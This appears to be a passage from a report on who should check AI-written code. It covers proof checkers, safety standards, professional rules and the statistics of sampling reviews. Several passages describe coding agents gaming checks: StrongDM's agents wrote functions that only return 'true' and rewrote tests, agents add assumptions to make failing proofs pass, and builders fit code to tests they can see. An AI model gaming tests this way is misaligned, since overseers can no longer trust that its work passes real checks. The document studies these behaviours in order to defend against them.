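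Three models then wrote 1,860 plans. The AI provider's system accepted 1,857 responses as having the right format, but the researchers' software accepted only nine plans as valid. The software enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that was missing from the models' instructions, and the researchers' own sample plan broke the same rule.

The figure of nine in 1,860 is therefore almost no evidence of the models' ability. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many planted faults the AI-written plans caught, because the experiment could no longer measure this fairly. The experiment does show how a check can break without anyone noticing. An engineer who looked only at the format check would have believed that 99.8% of the plans were fine.

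The only results on catching faults come from a program without AI, which applied a fixed pattern of inputs to each circuit. With 32 steps it caught 36 of the 124 faults, with 64 it caught 75, and with 128 only 78. The other 46 probably needed tests aimed at particular security rules, and only someone who knows those rules can write such tests.

### StrongDM's software factory

The security software company StrongDM relies so heavily on automated checks that it forbids people to write or review its AI team's code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer describes how a team of three began working this way in July 2025. McCarthy had noticed that newer models could keep improving a program over a long period, whereas older ones had piled up errors until the program failed. The ban on handwritten code started as "just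 a hunch" and a way to see how far the team could get without writing any.

The work didn't get far until tests were added, and then the agents began to cheat. If a test only checks that a function returns "true", an agent can write a function that always returns "true" and does nothing else. An agent can also rewrite a test stored with the code.

The team addressed this with scenarios, which describe a user doing a job from start to finish. It often stores them outside the code, much as a teacher keeps exam questions away from students. A model judges the results, and the team estimates the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. It calls this share "satisfaction".

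The team also built working copies of outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and imitate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. McCarthy says such copies were always possible to build but used to cost too much.

Hiding the scenarios is better than letting an agent write its own tests, because the agent can't easily tailor its code to scenarios it hasn't seen. But when a model judges the results, the engineer is again relying on an opinion, and that model may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. The copied services may also behave differently from the real ones. If the copy of Okta keeps a former employee's session open for a minute and the real one keeps it open for an hour, the scenarios will pass even though the real system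 may let that person in.

McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects or security incidents and no comparison with reviewed code. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw a demonstration, says that with this approach "no human even looks at the code". Because a demonstration can show the software working only in the cases on display, it can't show how many faults a reviewer would have found, which matters a great deal for a product that controls security.

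Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Newman and colleagues note that people online have also criticized the quality of the code such factories have published.

McCarthy suggests that each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on models, or $250,000 over 250 working days. That pays for both writing and testing the software, but some of the money could instead pay a person to read the riskiest parts.

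### How a proof checker works

Tests and scenarios cover only the cases someone runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. For the dosing function, an engineer could prove that the dose never exceeds 1,000 mg, whatever the weight.

A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, is one that someone has checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic. The number of steps is so large that people normally use a computer. Lean, the most popular such program among mathematicians, works roughly like this:

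1. A person or a model writes the statement to prove in Lean's language.
2. They write a proof, which can use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.
3. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a model can't get a bad step accepted by explaining it well. Writing proofs that a kernel can check used to be far too slow for most purposes. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

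Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, but only in a version that was a week out of date.

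In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. But an AI system at OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel and found more bugs, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught every one. Two checkers can fail together, just as two reviewers can, but Lean's kernel and nanoda don't have all the same faults.

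*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker from Lean's developers that comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. That proof relies on standard set theory and doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. The developers made a second version in another programming language because the same compiler bug is unlikely to occur in both.

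### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Even a perfect proof checker can't tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

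Lean accepts this as a properly written statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No one could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. The dosing function is more dangerous because the wrong statement about it is true, so an engineer can prove it. A proof that the dose is 15 times the number the function receives, up to the limit, is valid even if that number is in pounds.

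Some statements are also very hard to check. The Xena blog describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the most important definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it.

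A proof can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw a Lean file next to a paper might well think so.

The written proof can differ from the checked one too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the theorem's statement in Lean is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But people who want to know why it is true will read the written argument, which Lean hasn't checked. Similarly, proving something about a controller's code doesn't prove that the manual describes the code correctly.

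### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's model Claude helped find. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lies on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At Fagan's pace for preparing an inspection, one person working full time would need about 68 years to read it.

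The next day, mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did so by answering four questions, which an engineer could also ask about a proof for the pump:

| Question | Riemann hypothesis | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib | Someone who knows the well has to check the requirement |
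| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | The engineer can compile it |
| Does the proof establish that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared them | The engineer has to make sure the proof covers the code that runs the pump |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof | The same checkers can do this |

The first answer was unusually strong because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof appeared. Claude therefore could not choose an easier statement, whereas the model in the dosing example wrote its own specification.

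Sutherland (2026) published a log of many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 parts of the proof compiled. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude hadn't added an extra assumption that made the problem easy. The independent checker nanoda checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

Claude also helped with the checking. It had written con-leche, one of the checkers, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and Sutherland used Anthropic's coding agent to run the checks. But nobody has to trust Claude's opinion, because other people wrote nanoda and Lean's kernel, dozens of people compiled the code for themselves, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. If Claude had only read the proof and approved it, its approval would have been worth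 little, because it would have been judging its own work.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a real proof, unless someone asked it to. Some people had worried that an agent might do this secretly. The checks on the Riemann proof would have made it difficult anyway, because one trick would have had to fool several different programs.

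### How many engineering requirements are this precise?

Engineers can already prove some useful things. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties about it. The proof applies only to the model, so the company still relies on tests of both the model and the production code to show that they behave the same way.

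Access rules are well suited to proof because whether someone has access is always a yes-or-no question. Dose limits and rules for exchanging messages between computers are also fairly easy to state. Other requirements sound precise but are ambiguous. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput" while changing a chip. It could mean that the chip must handle one item every clock cycle, or a certain average number during busy periods, or that no item may wait too long. An agent can pick the wrong meaning and use it for both the circuit and the tests, which then agree with each other but not with what the user wanted.

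The pump has requirements of both kinds. Requiring a proof that it stops only after five consecutive seconds without flow would expose the counter that never resets, but not the start-up problem.

The engineer could ask for a more ambitious proof, such as one showing that the tank fills whenever the well has water. That proof can't succeed unless someone adds an assumption about how soon water reaches the flow meter. If a short list of assumptions includes "within five seconds", a person who knows the pump has a good chance of spotting the mistake. They would need to read only a page of requirements and assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code.

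However, an agent that only has to make the proof succeed can add the same assumption. Wang warns that an agent can "fix" a failing proof by adding assumptions about the surroundings until they rule out the failure. Someone other than the agent therefore has to approve every change to the requirements and assumptions, and inspect the pump if necessary.

Many requirements can't be written as theorems. No one can prove that a tired operator will notice an alarm, or that five seconds is a sensible limit for a well that nobody has measured. In the British analysis of control-system failures, inadequate specification caused far more of them than design and implementation did. Proving that the software met its specification would have prevented few of the failures that an inadequate specification caused.

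## What do standards, the law and professional rules require?

Even with good tests and a valid proof, an engineer may not be allowed to release the pump code alone. Safety standards can require a second person, and licensing laws can require a named engineer to take responsibility for the result. Other fields have no such rules, and each project decides for itself.

### More danger, more separation

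Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a document that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, and the developer must meet some of them "with independence".

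| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks that people followed the agreed process, has to be independent. Levels A and B also require independence in checking the software itself.

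For example, the software that moves an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, is normally level A. According to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools, the programmer can't write the tests for the detailed requirements behind the code. If the software reads its settings from a file, one person creates the file, another verifies it, and an independent reviewer confirms that the verification was sound. All of them can work for the same company and manager.

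The programmer may, however, write tests for the high-level requirements, because several people usually work those out together. When one person works with a model, nobody else has discussed the requirements, so that reason no longer applies.

Process plants and many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for systems that keep people safe. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much the function has to reduce the risk. The level reflects how often the danger arises as well as how bad the result would be. Before anyone relies on the system, an assessor has to judge whether it is safe enough, and the assessor's distance from the project grows with the level:

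| Level | Who may assess the system and its software |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organization for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 4 | An independent organization |

The pump might, for example, move a flammable solvent at a chemical plant, where running dry could heat the pump enough to start a fire. If the automatic stop is SIL 2, a colleague who has no part in the project and no responsibility for it could assess the stop. If the company has never built such a system, the assessor should come from another department. The upper levels therefore require something like the managerial independence in IEEE 1012, whereas DO-178C requires only a different person.

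### Would a second model count as independent?

Under IEC 61508, a language model could not serve as the assessor, because the assessor has to be a person, a department or an organization. A model could help the assessor read the evidence.

DO-178C is more flexible. As LDRA summarizes the rule, someone other than the developer must do the verification, but a tool may achieve the equivalent of a human check. A second model would have to count as a tool, since it isn't a person, and the developer would have to show that its check was as good as a person's. The rule is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. Two sessions of the same model give weak protection against that, and using a model from another company doesn't guarantee better protection.

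An engineer could also argue that the agent is the developer, so the engineer can serve as the independent reviewer. DO-178C gives this argument some support, because it lets the author of a requirement review code that somebody else wrote. A certification authority might reply that the engineer is the developer because they directed the agent. Even if the authority accepted the argument, levels A and B would still require a second person to verify the requirements that the engineer wrote.

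### When nobody checks a tool's output

Engineers already use many tools that write or check code. Before a developer can skip or reduce human verification of a tool's output, DO-178C requires someone to show that the tool can be trusted for the job. This is called tool qualification, and it isn't needed if people fully verify the output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out five levels of qualification, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

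| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent whose output nobody verified would fall in the top row. For level A software, the agent's makers would have to develop the agent about as rigorously as the flight software itself, writing requirements for its behavior and showing that every part meets them. Nobody can do this for a model whose behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training.

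A model used as a reviewer might need only TQL-5. The company would specify what the reviewer must do in its project and show that it does so there. This is much easier, but three problems remain. "Find the faults" is too vague to test, so the company would have to name the faults. Results on one kind of code may not hold for another, as the gap between models' scores on short programs and on real security flaws shows. And a model can answer the same question differently on different days, or change when its provider updates it.

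Freezing the model's version and settings would deal with much of the last problem. Giving it a narrow job, such as checking that every number in a specification has a unit, would help with the other two. A company could also let an unqualified model search for a proof and qualify only the proof checker, if people had approved the statement being proved.

### Nvidia's plan for an AI reviewer

Carmakers have a similar rule in ISO 26262, their standard for safety-related electronics. They combine two ratings of each tool, one for whether it could introduce or miss an error and one for how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If a catch is very likely, the tool doesn't need qualification.

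In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) use this route for a model that reviews software requirements at Nvidia, which supplies computers for cars. They estimate that comparing the documents by hand would involve tens of millions of pairs and take tens of thousands of working days. Their tool divides the work into eight phases, only one of which relies mainly on a language model. The tool can flag problems but can't edit the requirements, and they tune it to miss as few defects as possible, even if this means more false alarms.

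They acknowledge that the tool could fail to report an error. But they expect it to need no qualification, because people also review the requirements and later steps offer further chances to find the error. They add the condition that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate.

The argument depends on those people continuing to look for errors. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias and complacency among the risks, and the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews found few of the problems it had missed. If Nvidia's engineers also overlooked what the model missed, the rating would overstate the chance of a later step catching an error. Planting faults in the requirements would show whether this happens.

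### What aviation and safety specialists say

A certification authority wants evidence as well as working software, and models can produce documents quickly. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety suggests that AI could generate documents that support certification. Graydon and Lehman, two NASA researchers, were skeptical of such proposals. They set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz" in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). An assurance argument explains, step by step, why the evidence shows that a system is safe.

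NASA researchers concluded that engineers should treat any argument a model writes as experimental and review it line by line until repeatable studies prove models reliable, according to *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025). That review may use up much of the time the model saved. Kirilenko works for Parasoft, which sells AI-assisted testing tools and would benefit from a more favorable conclusion. He thinks the savings are real but agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the final argument.

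Asked whether code from a language model can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262, Ladkin (2025) writes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that "the quick answer is 'no'". He points out that IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and that nobody would accept a model's claim that it had met them all.

This is a good reason not to accept a model-generated claim of compliance, but a weaker reason to reject the code if qualified people write the requirements, verify the result and produce the documents. They would lose much of the speed that made the model attractive. Ladkin also mentions a new document in preparation, ISO/IEC 22440, but it concerns neural networks that run inside a safety system, and the pump controller contains none, even if a neural network wrote its code.

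By April 2026, some specialists also worried that people would reject language models without good reason. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against both this and relying on the models too much. They sort uses by how much the model does on its own, how much harm an error could cause, and how easily people can inspect the output. By that reasoning, using a model to suggest hazards an engineer may have missed is much safer than using one to write the code for the emergency stop.

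### The engineer who seals the work

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts a seal on plans for structures such as bridges and takes personal responsibility for them. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which the model law for the states defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design, does not meet this standard.

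That is a serious obstacle to asking a model for a complete design and then checking it. An engineer who gets 200 pages of drawings in an hour could read every page carefully and still not have been in responsible charge. They would have to make the important decisions during the design, such as which loads a beam must carry and what happens if a support fails. The three hours Sumner spent deciding how to translate Bun's patterns look more like responsible charge than any amount of reading after the merge.

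NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in its Case 24-2. An engineer had relied on a supervisor to check reports and designs, but the supervisor retired. The engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on polluted groundwater and another to draft plans for the site, then gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found dimensions that didn't line up and missing safety features, some of which local rules required. The board objected to the engineer sealing plans without staying in responsible charge of them, but not to AI drafting tools as such.

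The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise says that AI cannot be accountable for a project or replace a licensed engineer's judgment. Neither position requires a second engineer. An engineer who works alone can design and seal a small building, although local officials usually review the plans.

Most software falls outside this system. The organization that runs the US licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it. Many states also exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the pump's engineer may not have a seal.

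### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice lowered the scores of even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI.

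The same article sets a much stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. This is one of the few laws that require a second human check specifically because an AI produced the first answer.

None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*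 confirms that the delay covers the whole group of rules that includes Article 14.

Even then, Article 14 will cover the oversight of high-risk AI systems, not everything that people design with AI. It would cover a model that acts as a safety component in a city's water supply, but not the pump controller, which runs ordinary code, even if AI wrote that code. If the manufacturer put a model inside the pump, whether Article 14 applied would depend on another law. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendment exempts products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from direct application of the Act and lets the European Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

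One duty in the Act already applies to the engineer's employer. Companies that use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which could include teaching them what errors coding agents make. But the company can meet that duty without having anyone review the code.

### Projects that write their own rules

Where no regulator steps in, projects have given very different answers to the question of who checks AI-generated work. StrongDM forbids people to review its AI team's code. Debian's volunteers, who maintain an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, debated the question for weeks and voted on eight proposals in August 2026.

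The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI. It expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and holds them responsible for it. Voters preferred this option to a ban (287 to 115) and to a proposal that contributors should disclose substantial help from AI (203 to 148). The winning option only encourages disclosure, so a colleague may not know that a change needs a different kind of scrutiny.

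Debian's resolution requires human review, but contributors can review their own work. Debian's existing practices may bring in a second reader, but the resolution doesn't require one. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* makes a similar criticism.

The software security foundation OWASP is stricter about what a model may do. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers to give every AI-written change a human owner, to have a person review and approve it before merging, and never to treat a model's approval as a substitute. It also tells them to record who approved what and which model wrote it. For login systems and other code that attackers are likely to target, it says developers should write the tests by hand.

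One developer could still prompt the agent, read the result and approve it without breaking these rules. *AI-Assisted Secure Coding*, an appendix to a separate OWASP standard, bars agents from approving, merging or deploying their own work. Its strictest level also separates the jobs of generating, reviewing, approving and deploying a change. A project following that level would need more than one person, unless it let other agents fill some of the roles.

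The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving vehicles, recommends that authors review their code with a model that didn't write it, in a new session, until the model finds nothing more to report. Authors must also review the whole change themselves before asking a colleague to read it.

OWASP's advice and Debian's community rules are not legally binding. A company that ignores the OWASP cheat sheet will not lose a license, but it may struggle to justify that decision to a customer after a security breach.

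### Who paid for Deloitte's missing references

A firm can also be responsible under an ordinary contract for AI work it didn't check. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to examine the system that penalizes people on welfare who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's report, dated July 4, 2025, cited academic work that doesn't exist and included a quote that doesn't appear in the Federal Court judgment it was attributed to.

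Neither Deloitte nor the department caught this before publication. An academic who studies welfare noticed it (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). When a journalist passed on the academic's concerns, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day.

The department posted a corrected version of Deloitte's report on its website on the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes these changes and reports that the firm admitted using AI. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte later refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value.

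In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm had the staff and procedures for a second check and knew it would have to answer for the report. A reader without special expertise could have found the false references by trying to look them up.

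## Where should limited independent checking go?

An engineer working alone with a model can usually get a few afternoons of outside help, but not enough for someone else to read everything the model writes.

Suppose the pump's engineer can buy 40 hours of an outside engineer's time. At Fagan's pace of 125 lines an hour, the outsider could read 5,000 lines. Bun's agents wrote that many in about four minutes at their fastest. The pump's engineer has to choose whether the outsider checks the specification, the riskiest changes or a random sample of everything.

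### What each choice can find

Reading the specification takes little effort, however much code there is. It is also the most likely way to expose the problem with the pump's five seconds, provided the outsider has the pump's manual or can spend an hour at the well. But an agent can still write a counter that never resets, even if the specification is perfect.

Checking the riskiest changes directs the limited hours to where a fault would do the most harm. For a configuration change, *Agentic Code Review* recommends an automatic check and a glance. For a change to payments, it recommends tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a responsible person. There is some evidence that a checker can choose what to check better than chance. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model that could look up only one line of a faulty draft picked the line with the error 32% of the time, compared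 with 15% for a random pick.

But someone has to rank the risks. The pump's shutdown rule is only a few lines long, so a ranking by size would put it near the bottom. If the agent that wrote the code also ranks the risks, the same misunderstanding may affect both the code and the ranking. Ratings from several other models, as in the trial that nudged physicians, might help.

A random sample finds few faults. If the outsider reads 60 of 3,000 changes, any particular dangerous change has a 2% chance of being among them. But a sample can show how often faults get past the usual checks, including in changes that everyone thought were safe.

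### Sion and April's plan for a separate verifier

In the framework Sion and April published in October 2026, people spend their limited time on a document called a Verification Contract instead of the code. For each requirement, the contract lists what someone must demonstrate before release and what evidence will count. A person approves it before any code exists, so the builder can't change the claims to suit the code it wrote.

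One of their examples is the requirement that users can read only their own documents. The contract turns this into several guarantees, such as that a deleted document never reappears, and calls for tests that run long sequences of requests. It also records as an open question whether an administrator may read everything. A contract for the pump might require a bench test that starts with an empty pipe, and whoever wrote that test would have to ask how long the pipe takes to fill.

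The framework distinguishes four gaps between what people want and what the software does:

| Gap | Example with the pump | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The operator wants the pump to restart when the well refills, but nobody wrote that down | A person approves the contract, and the verifier reports ambiguities |
| Conformance | The counter never resets, although the specification means five seconds in a row | The verifier's tests |
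| Evaluation | The code passes the tests the builder can see but fails others drawn from the same specification | The verifier keeps its tests secret from the builder |
| Model | Water takes eight seconds to reach the flow meter | Experience in use leads to a revised contract |

The verifier is a model in a separate session. It first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, and freezes them. Then it reads the code, plants small faults to see whether its tests detect them, and adds more tests. When it finds a real fault, it gives the builder an input that triggers the fault, but not the test or a fix. A builder that saw the tests could write code just to pass them, and a verifier that repaired the code would become a second builder. The final report lists what nobody has verified, and a person decides whether to release.

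Sion and April tested the two-phase verifier but not the contract or the report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. All of its final programs were correct, so the researchers compared how well different sets of tests caught 46 planted faults. Over five runs, the builder's own tests caught about 85% of them, and tests from a new session of the same model caught about 95%. The builder had usually handled the subtle cases correctly but hadn't tested them.

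A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, also caught only about 85%. The comparison used a single pair of models, so nobody can tell whether this was because GPT-5.5 came from another company or because it was worse at writing tests. Still, the result suggests that an engineer should open a new session before paying for a second provider.

Working before seeing the code also helped the Claude verifier identify unclear points in the specification, such as whether an empty payment key is valid, but none of the verifiers' questions were about administrators.

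The independent tests would have worked poorly as an automatic condition for release. If any failed test had blocked release, the two-phase Claude verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of these blocks happened because the researchers' software couldn't run certain tests and counted them as failures, but correcting that would still have left eight blocked runs. Someone has to investigate the disputed tests, and that takes some of the 40 hours.

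### Wang's four mechanisms

Wang breaks independence down into four mechanisms that don't rely on the models being different:

| Mechanism | Fault it addresses | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authority to accept | The agent weakens a test, or treats an unfinished check as a pass | Not directly |
| Independently written requirements | The code and tests share one misreading of what the user wants | Not directly |
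| Varied methods | One way of checking keeps missing the same kind of fault | Yes, with people and with models |
| Protected tests | The agent fits its code to the tests it can see | Partly |

Wang's essay tests none of them on a real design. Its accompanying program uses invented records, and the claim that protected checks reduce tampering is a hypothesis for others to test. The closest evidence on authority is that naming a safety lead made teams of agents build safer programs, but the lead could also change the code.

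The evidence best supports combining different kinds of checks. The railway experiment favored pairing a code checker with a tester. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) finds that models and a static analyzer catch different security flaws, although Snyk sells the analyzer and used its findings as the answer key. *Agentic Code Review* describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 flagged locations, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. The tools may find different faults, or many of their comments may be false alarms, which seldom coincide.

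Hidden tests can expose faults that visible ones miss. Sion and April cite a study in which leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones. In Sion and April's own experiment, however, the builder passed the hidden tests every time.

For small teams, Wang suggests making the main tests read-only for the agent, requiring approval for any change to the requirements, and holding some tests back until the work is finished. The pump's engineer could ask the outsider to talk to the operator and write ten bench tests without showing them to the engineer or the agent. This would take a few hours and provide independently written requirements and protected tests.

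### What 60 clean approvals show

Suppose the outsider checks 60 randomly chosen approvals and finds no fault. If a share p of all approvals were faulty, the chance of getting 60 clean ones would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true fault rate were above about 5%, a clean sample would happen less than one time in 20, so the outsider can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a shortcut for estimating this upper limit, called the rule of three, in which you divide 3 by the number of clean items.

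Even with this result, some approvals could be faulty. At a rate of 4%, a thousand approvals would include 40 faulty ones. The outsider would need 299 clean approvals to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which calculates the 2,995 figure, also explains that the checker must fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the results look good can't use this formula.

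The formula also assumes that the outsider never misses a fault. If the outsider missed 43% of them, as the students who checked code in the railway experiment did, 60 clean approvals would show only that the true rate was below about 8.5% (4.9% divided by 0.57).

The number of errors can also grow even when the error rate is low. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

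If each change had 61 lines, the median at the company that doubled its output, reading 60 changes would take about 29 of the 40 hours, which is a lot of time to spend estimating the fault rate. The pump's engineer would probably do better to spend the first ten hours on the specification and the well, and most of the rest on code that starts, stops or overrides the pump. Checking a few randomly chosen changes could still reveal that the risk ranking is wrong, but if ten had no faults, the engineer could conclude only that the fault rate was below 26%.

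A large company can check a smaller share of its changes, because the sample size depends on the rate it wants to rule out, not on how many changes it makes. For a company that makes 50,000 changes a year, a sample of 299 is only 0.6% of them.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

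Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so about four remain.

Researchers have used the method on software inspections since 1992. Its main weakness, as Theodoro (2026) explains in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, is that it fails when the two lists depend on each other. If reviewers find the same faults easy to spot, their lists overlap more, and the estimate of how many faults neither of them found is too low.

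In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard defects, two code readers would each find 80 defects, with 68 in common, so they would estimate a total of about 94. Together they would have found 92, so they would think about two remained when there were eight. A code reader and a tester would also find 80 each, but with only 63 in common. They would estimate that about five remained when there were three.

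Two sessions of one model are likely to err in the same direction as the two code readers. Their findings could match almost entirely, which would suggest that almost no faults were left, even though both sessions had missed the same hard ones.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the second reviewer also listed six faults that weren't real, the list would grow from 24 to 30 and the estimate would rise from 40 to 50. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out this distortion for lists that contain false matches. Someone should therefore confirm the findings before counting them, and decide whether differently worded comments describe the same fault.

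### Planting faults to measure a reviewer

A company can measure how often a reviewer, human or model, catches faults by planting some in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewer finds. The company has to keep that copy out of the release. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

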